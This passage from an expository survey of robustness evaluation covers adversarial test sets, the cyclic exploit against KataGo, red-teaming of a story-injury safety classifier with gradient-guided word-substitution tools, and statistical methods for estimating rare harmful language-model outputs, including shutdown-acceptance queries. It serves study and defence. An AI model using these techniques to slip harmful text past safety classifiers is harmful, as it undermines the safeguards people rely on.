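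A test like this gives much better evidence about the cause of a failure than a collection of miscellaneous mistakes, because the wrong answers follow a pattern the researchers predicted. It also doesn't depend on the mistakes of any particular model. But it can only find shortcuts that somebody already suspects, and a model that passes may be using other shortcuts.

#### Human writers and checklists

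People can look for weaknesses without starting from a theory. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three rounds in which people wrote inference questions to fool a model and found out immediately whether each attempt had worked. For example, given a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 and closed in 1990, a writer might add "The bridge was open for more than fifty years", hoping the model couldn't subtract. After each round, the researchers set aside some questions as a test and trained a stronger model for the next writers to try to fool. Training on the collected questions also gave the best results at the time on several ordinary inference tests.

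Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took a more systematic approach with CheckList, which is based on methods for testing software. A tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes tests for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) lists three types. For a system that judges whether restaurant reviews are positive, they might look like this:

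- A minimum functionality test checks a simple case. "The food was not good" should count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should leave the answer the same.
- A directional test changes something that should matter. Adding "I will never go back" should not make the review more positive.

Most attacks on image classifiers correspond to the invariance test. The directional test can catch the opposite fault, where a system's output stays the same after a change that should affect it.

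Ribeiro and colleagues found serious failures in commercial and research systems. One team used CheckList to find new bugs in its own commercial system, which had already been tested extensively. In another study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. These numbers measure how much the method helps testers and don't give a failure rate for comparing models. Like the results for HANS and the reading passages, they come from systems that are now at least six years old.

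### Whether adversarially built tests are fair

Researchers turned to adversarial test sets partly because ordinary ones no longer separated good models from better ones. Bowman and Dahl agree that this was a problem. By 2021, models had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks in GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, yet experts could easily find simple questions that the models got wrong. But Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting questions current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test consisting only of those mistakes.

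They also worry that a new model can score best on such a test by making different mistakes from the model used for selection, without making fewer, as in the example with two networks. A developer could encourage this by avoiding that model's training data. Because the selection removes everything the older model can already do, a new model could also lose some of those skills without anyone noticing.

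Phang and colleagues tested these concerns using 18 language models and four collections of questions. They filtered the questions with AFLite, which uses one model to represent each question as a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, removes the test questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process on the rest.

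Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for every model. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Models built on the same pretrained base as the filtering model lost the most accuracy.

The rankings also changed depending on which model did the filtering, so they aren't reliable. The cause may be bias in the filtered tests, but Phang and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. On the two inference tests, strong filtering left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, only slightly better than guessing. With scores so close together, a few lucky answers can change the order. On a test of 500 questions, for instance, a score of 40% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

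Filtering can also favour questions that have no clear answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some people argue that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several inference collections are significantly ambiguous.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous. If a model disagrees with the official answer on 40% of the ambiguous questions and 5% of the clear ones, a test made from its mistakes has 80 ambiguous questions and 40 clear ones. The ambiguous share has risen from a fifth to two-thirds. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite similarly selected a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. On such questions, a model can lose marks for giving an answer that many people would accept.

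There is less evidence about questions written by people. On Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, a reading test built in a similar way, all models did worse than on ordinary tests, and scores seemed to fall most for the models that the writers had tried to fool. Phang's group caution that there were too few such datasets to draw strong conclusions, and they do not reject adversarial test sets altogether.

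These objections count mainly against using the scores to rank models. If people agree on the right answer and a model gets it wrong, that is a real mistake, however the tester found the question. But a fixed test built against an older model has the same limitation as a transfer attack. A new model may do well on the test and still fail on questions written to fool that model.

Bowman and Dahl would prefer ordinary tests with better questions and more carefully checked answers, but these tests need many more questions as models improve. A few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. They also see a place for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool each of several systems and compare how hard it is to find valid mistakes.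 Every system then faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses, but people have to write and check new ones whenever a system changes.

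## Rare failures in systems that perform well on average

The best Go programs play far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The adversary won almost every game against KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. A lack of skill can't explain KataGo's losses, though it might explain the mistakes of many of the systems that failed on rotated photographs or distracting sentences, since those systems were no better than people at the task.

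### An opponent trained against one program

KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. The network gives each move a probability and estimates the chance of winning from the current position, and the search uses these outputs to look ahead. The size of a search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

KataGo had trained against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained their program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need its weights or gradients.

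The attacking program started with random weights, and a random player loses to KataGo almost every time. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. Later they also let KataGo search further ahead.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

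Because this result could be dismissed as a quirk of the scoring rules, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers trained a second attacker against this protected version, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself.

### The cyclic weakness

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

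The attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo with ten million visits per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. More search reduces the problem but isn't a practical solution, because a single move with ten million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

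The second attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. This makes sense only if the attacker is exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, enough that one might otherwise suspect it had simply become a better player.

People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

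The expert also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players have used the strategy against several more. The attacking program transferred poorly, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. Those figures alone would have understated how widespread the weakness was, because a person who understood the strategy could adapt it to each opponent.

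This result shows that a system with high average skill can still fail in simple ways. It doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in other superhuman systems, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo won all 50 test games against the original attacker while using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against networks with this defence, and it started winning again.

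*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports tests of this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. One was a training contest of nine rounds, in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat that defender. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences:

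| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, with passing restricted | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
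| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

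In the nine-round contest, each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games, but it did not learn to handle cyclic attacks in general. The later attacks differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in what lies inside it. These changes matter little to a human player, but they were enough to beat the defender.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. The vision transformer's vulnerability makes this explanation less likely, although a much deeper transformer might do better. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the strategies it handles badly.

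The defences did make attacks require more computation. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little computation, and a defender that could train against enough varied attacks might eventually become robust. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks.

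### A classifier for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make one kind of failure extremely rare. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a separate classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed when it let such a continuation through.

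The researchers made the classifier very cautious by having it block any continuation with an injury score above roughly 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked the ones that got through about as much as unfiltered ones. This caution barely reduced quality because the language model could write another continuation when the classifier rejected one.

To find the remaining failures, the researchers paid contractors to write stories that contained an injury but got a low score, and added these to the training data. They used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful stories and produce more examples. In the last round, the contractors also had two tools:

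- The first highlighted the words that most affected the score, using the size of the gradient for each word.
- The second suggested replacements for any word the contractor clicked on, sorted by how much each one lowered the score.

The tools do part of the work of a gradient-based attack, while the person makes sure that the text still makes sense and still contains an injury. They saved time both before and after adversarial training:

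| Classifier | Minutes per failure, without tools | Minutes per failure, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After adversarial training | 44 | 26 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure but made no measurable difference on random examples. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. One of the two intermediate versions missed three.

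Two misses in 100,033 random examples is about one failure per 50,000. Someone reading random examples one by one would need a long time to find a failure, while a contractor with the tools could produce one in under half an hour.

The doubling also needs some qualification. Ziegler and colleagues found that the contractors tended to write borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers, such as a story that only implies a death. When the researchers used the tools themselves, they could produce more blatant failures.

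The team later concluded that its first public account of the project had been too positive and that the classifier fell well short of its goal. In about 40 minutes, one member had used the tools to write a continuation with an explicit, violent death, and the classifier gave it an injury score of 0.10%. The classifier also failed on stories like those it was trained on. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-written stories, most of which contained injuries.

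The team also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' examples. But the team did not consider the project good evidence against adversarial training, because they had used a small model and rarely updated it while the contractors were working.

### What a clean random test can establish

If one classifier misses two cases and another misses three, the difference is too small to show which is more reliable. Many tests find no failures, and even then the number of tests limits what an evaluator can conclude.

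Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

An evaluator can exclude, at 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the upper bound is

p ≤ 3/N

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, since the tests set only an upper limit. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the evaluator would need 300 million tests without a failure.

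If the test finds failures, the 3 rises to about 6.3 for two failures and 7.8 for three. For the injury classifiers, this gives upper bounds of 0.26% and 0.32% on the failure rate among continuations that contain an injury. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure the reliability of a classifier this good.

The bound is also valid only if the tests are independent, they come from the same mix of inputs that the system will receive in use, and the evaluator notices every failure. Rewording one question 10,000 times produces far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

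An attacker violates the second of these conditions. Suppose an electronic lock with a ten-digit code has a fault that lets one other code open it. If an evaluator tried ten thousand random wrong codes, almost certainly none would work, and the evaluator could correctly report that fewer than 0.03% of random codes would open it. But anyone who has found the faulty code can open the lock every time. The bound limits how often random inputs cause failures, but an attacker needs to find only one input that causes a failure, and ruling out such an input requires a certificate.

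KataGo is a practical example of this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited these weaknesses. Even a large number of ordinary games was not a representative sample of the games a trained attacker would play.

### Testing more often where failures are likely

Even without an attacker, 300 million tests may be out of reach. Importance sampling reduces the number by testing suspicious inputs more often than they would occur in use, then correcting for this. If an input x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) in the test, each failure counts as

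P(x)/Q(x)

instead of 1. The average over all tests is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, provided that Q gives some probability to every input that causes a failure.

Suppose a driving system fails only in heavy snow at night, which makes up one in 100,000 trips, and that it fails on a tenth of those trips. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. An evaluator runs 1,000 simulated trips, half of them in heavy snow at night, and sees about 50 failures. To correct for the extra snowy nights, the evaluator weights each failure by the real share of such trips divided by their share in the simulation, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. If the evaluator had instead sampled 1,000 trips at random from ordinary driving, they would almost certainly have seen no failures.

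The evaluator in this example already suspected that the system fails on snowy nights. If it also fails in low sun and the test includes hardly any such trips, the estimate will usually be too low, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from the results.

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed using the failures of weaker versions of an agent to guide the search for failures of the final version. Weaker versions fail more often, so their failures take fewer trials to find. The method assumes that the final version fails in similar situations.

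The Go experiments give mixed evidence for that assumption. Wang and colleagues found it useful to start training their attacker against weak versions of KataGo. But an attacker trained only against an early version did poorly against later ones, and the final attacker did poorly against the early version. Different versions of the same program therefore seem to have partly different weaknesses.

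### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting doesn't require a guess about which inputs are dangerous, but it does require a score that shows how close each input comes to causing a failure. For an image classifier, the score could be the wrong label's lead over the correct one, which is negative as long as the answer is right. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the failure probability as a product:

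P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × …

The levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise until the last one is the point of failure. No single factor has to be small, so a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each of them:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level so that the best 100 inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
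4. Change each copy at random, rejecting changes that take it back below the level, so that the copies spread out over the inputs that reach it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until inputs start to fail.

If the method takes six levels, each reached by a tenth of the inputs, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This requires several thousand inputs plus the random changes in step 4. Ordinary testing would need three million inputs to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

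Webb and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2019. It works well if the score rises gradually as inputs get closer to a failure. The faulty lock has no such score, because it stays shut whether a code has nine correct digits or none. The method can also go wrong if the random changes are too small. All the inputs may then descend from a few early survivors and cover only one kind of failure.

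### Rare outputs of small language models

Researchers need to know the true probability to measure the error of such an estimate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) therefore chose a task small enough to check by brute force. They gave language models with one, two or four layers random text of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or Python code. The task was to estimate how often each model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one.

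The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens about four times in that many runs, so the measured values for the rarest events are imprecise. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of the target tokens even once.

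They compared two importance-sampling methods with two methods that never look for an input that produces the token:

- The first importance-sampling method raises the probability of words that push the model towards the target token, treating each position in the text separately.
- The second changes the text one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find combinations of words that matter only together.
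- The third method splits the model's internal values for each input into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.
- The fourth assumes that the target token's lead over the other tokens follows a normal distribution and reads the probability off its tail.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than recombination. Fitting a normal distribution was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, which suggests that the middle of a distribution predicts its extremes poorly. Importance sampling that treats positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the guided walk worked best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of words.

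Importance sampling still depends on finding an input that causes the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a seemingly random string. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. This is why they remain interested in methods like recombination, even though these gave poorer results.

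#### How to score an estimate

The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers score errors. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton use the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where they are usually the more dangerous mistake. But the loss is infinite if the estimate is zero, and many of the estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

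Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal values instead of its text. They replace the unknown distribution of those values with a fitted one, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

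When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to estimate too high. An evaluator who wants to avoid a false sense of security might reasonably prefer recombination even though it is more biased.

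All of these results concern a single token from a tiny model. The failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions, and nobody has shown that the same methods work for those.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized commercial models. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has received a good answer may later receive a bad one. They measured each query's probability of producing a bad answer, which is informative even when no bad answer has appeared in testing.

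Small probabilities add up over many queries. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries and a probability of one in 100,000 for each, this is about 63%.

Usually a few queries are much riskier than the rest, so the forecast concentrates on these. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, these points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. They extend the line to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

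For example, suppose that the worst query in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries might never have seen a bad answer.

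The researchers tested the method on models from 2024, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For harmful answers, the forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

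The forecasts were more accurate in a test with multiple-choice questions, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. Each query was a different set of instructions describing the model's role. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, but 0.14 in cases where none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one. These cases matter most because an ordinary test would have revealed no problem. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

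The line depends on only ten queries, so a different random sample can give a noticeably different forecast. The sample may also be too small to include the most dangerous kind of query, in which case the line describes the wrong part of the distribution. The largest test covered a thousandfold increase, but a popular model answers billions of queries, so forecasting real use would require extending the line much further than anyone has checked.

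The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Searching directly for failures is an alternative, but they say it can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and can miss others because it covers the wrong inputs or stops too soon.

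## How to design a robustness evaluation

Random tests, attacks and proofs provide different information, so an evaluator has to decide what they want to know before choosing a test. Suppose a carmaker has a classifier that takes a cropped camera picture of a road sign and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 30". The carmaker wants to know whether the classifier is robust.

### State the claim

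Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing robustness: to defend against an attacker, to find the worst that an unpredictable environment could do, and to compare machines with people. For the road-sign classifier, these lead to different claims:

- Vandals cannot make the classifier misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it.
- Dirt, snow and fading will not make it misread a sign that drivers can still read.
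- Small changes to a picture affect its answers no more than they affect a person's.

Each claim also needs numbers, or no experiment could contradict it. The company might claim that stickers covering up to 5% of a stop sign cause a wrong label on fewer than 1% of signs, in daylight, at 10 to 40 metres. The drawback of this precision is that the claim doesn't cover driving at night. Critics also have to test the claim within its stated limits to refute it. If someone fools the classifier by covering a fifth of the sign, they have found a useful limitation, but they haven't shown that the claim is false.

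### Choose the threat model from the use

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what their input has to preserve, and look for a real case of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing example |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid automatic detection |
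| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The standard small-perturbation test is closest to the case of an attacker whose changes must be imperceptible, and "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no real example of that case. Vandals trying to fool a self-driving car don't need their changes to be invisible. They could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in storms, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. The car therefore has to cope with missing and misleading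 signs however good its classifier is, perhaps by using a map, so the company should test the whole car as well as the network.

Stickers still belong in the threat model, because a confidently misread sign may be harder for the car to handle than a missing one. The company should also decide which mistakes are dangerous and count them separately, since reading "stop" as "speed limit 80" is much worse than reading "speed limit 50" as "speed limit 40". Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware detectors, whose developers may care only about harmful programs that are classified as harmless.

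### Set the budget and check the labels

For stickers, the share of the sign they cover is a more natural budget than a pixel norm. But two short strips of black tape can turn a 3 into an 8, so the company should show the altered signs to several people, for about as long as a driver would see them, and exclude any sign whose label they dispute. It should also report how many it excluded. Without these checks, the score mixes the classifier's errors with invalid labels.

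Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set the largest budget for each distortion at the point where it confused people, or where a network trained against that distortion fell below 25% accuracy. They set the smallest budget at a level that such a network could withstand with almost no loss of accuracy. Outside this range, all networks do well or all do badly, so the test can't distinguish between them.

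### Fix the attacker's knowledge and effort

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the method is public and only the key is secret. A defence may keep a secret if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The weights of the road-sign classifier are a poor secret by this standard, because anyone can buy the car and try to extract them, and the company can't quickly replace the network in every car it has sold.

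White-box testing probably overstates what an ordinary vandal can do. The company could also report results for a weaker attacker, but it shouldn't weaken the attacker by limiting its computation. As Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate stays the same. Attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with full access usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without access to the weights may need more than 100,000 queries.

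If the company runs several attacks, it should combine the results sign by sign. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 signs and another fools it on a different 30. Robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but the company should report 40%, because an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60 signs. The evaluator also has to rule out gradient masking, for example by planting an error and checking that the attack finds it.

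### Hold back some kinds of attack

Developers usually test a network on the same kind of perturbation they trained it on. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can use every perturbation the training allowed for, plus others. For example, if developers trained a classifier on images altered with stickers, an unforeseen attacker could use stickers or mud.

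Kang and colleagues measured how well robustness carries over to new kinds of change. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with six attacks that most of the networks had not been trained on. Two attacks added artificial fog or snow, optimised to cause a particular wrong label. The others warped the image, altered its JPEG-compressed form, overlaid a wavy texture, or changed pixels within a limit on the L1 norm (the summed size of all the pixel changes). Randomly generated versions of the four new attacks (fog, snow, JPEG and texture) had little effect, and optimised snow with faint flakes caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

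They scored each network at six strengths of an attack A:

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

A score of 100 therefore means that the network did as well as networks trained against that very attack. The results for networks trained on L-infinity perturbations were:

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
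|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a moderate perturbation budget helped against all these attacks. Beyond a budget of 8/255, the networks became less robust to the other six attacks, which an evaluator who tested only L-infinity perturbations would have missed. Training on L2 perturbations raised the average score to 50.7. Training on both norms together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. These networks are from 2019, and the attacks aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the networks with each other than for estimating how often an attacker would succeed.

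The carmaker could let its developers train the network on stickers and pixel changes while a separate team reserves mud, snow, faded paint and branch shadows for the final test. The team can use these tests only once to measure robustness to unforeseen changes, because developers who see the results may adjust the training to them.

### Report a curve

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget ε, so a single score describes one point on a curve. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation of each image gives the whole curve in one run. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose smallest known successful perturbation is larger than ε.

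Suppose that an evaluator attacks two classifiers on five signs and finds these perturbations, in 255ths of the brightness range:

| | Smallest perturbation found for each sign | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1, 3, 9, 10, 11 | 60% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 5, 6, 7, 7, 9 | 100% | 20% |

Classifier B is better at the smaller budget and worse at the larger one, so a leaderboard that used only one budget would mislead anyone who cared about the other.

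In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found many such reversals among real networks. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places across the L-infinity budgets. However, they observed only one pair change order at L-infinity budgets above the standard one, so rankings at those larger budgets may be more stable than the overall figures suggest.

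One proposal is to rank networks by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best real one. This avoids choosing a budget, but it averages over a range that continues until even the imaginary network fails on every image, whether or not people could still recognise the pictures. The evaluator still has to choose a norm. The attacks also all use gradients, so the method isn't reliable for defences that mask gradients. The curve itself is more useful than the area for the carmaker, because the company can look at the sizes of change it expects on the road.

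#### The price of a defence

The report should also give the accuracy on unaltered signs. Suppose that an ordinary classifier reads 99% of unaltered signs and 10% of attacked ones correctly, while a defended classifier reads 97% and 60%. If attackers have altered a share q of all signs, the two have the same overall accuracy when

0.99(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.97(1 − q) + 0.60q

which gives q of about 4%. Below that, the defended classifier makes more mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph of this kind in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defence was never the best choice at any level.

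This comparison gives every mistake the same weight. If the attacked signs are mostly stop signs at busy junctions, the company might reasonably choose the defended classifier at a much lower q.

### What a leaderboard score leaves out

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, using one budget for the L2 norm and one for the L-infinity norm. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 defences from RobustBench and other sources, using 1,000 images for each. The highest accuracy was 67.8% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 53.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. The CIFAR-10 network from 2024 had already reached 74%, so these scores are not records. Several of the strongest published defences still fail on about a third of CIFAR-10 images at the standard budget.

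The scores depend heavily on the norm. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks had these robust accuracies:

| Norm used in training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (joint highest scorer) | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

The two ResNet-18 networks have the same design and come from the same developers, so they give the fairest comparison. Someone who looked only at the L-infinity column would choose the network that almost always fails under the L1 attack.

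On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% at the standard L2 budget, while the largest set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled reduced it to 15.5%. For L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. Leaderboard positions don't measure how a network handles rotated, muddy or partly covered signs. The carmaker could therefore use RobustBench to choose a training method, but not to support its claim about stickers.

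### Publish the model and renew the attacks

Carlini and colleagues urge developers to release their code and the exact network they tested. When Athalye's group examined the defences from ICLR 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Independent checks are also rare, with about one paper re-evaluating existing defences in 2019 for every ten that proposed new ones.

Publishing the classifier would help vandals as well as researchers. The carmaker might instead give outside testers full access under a confidentiality agreement and publish the attack code, the settings and the results. Readers would then have to trust the testers, which is a weaker basis for the claim than a check anyone can repeat.

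The company also needs to decide whether to keep the same test for later versions. A static test set takes less work than a renewed one, and its scores are comparable because every version faces identical pictures. But a static test in effect makes the attacker move first. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. A renewed test attacks each version directly, but a lower score could mean either a weaker classifier or a better attack. The company can separate the two by running the new attack on the old version as well. It should then correct the old version's score. If a defence was reported to score 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want future papers to quote 80%.

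### The completed plan for the road-sign classifier

The company could combine five tests:

| Test | What a good result would justify | What a bad result would justify | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
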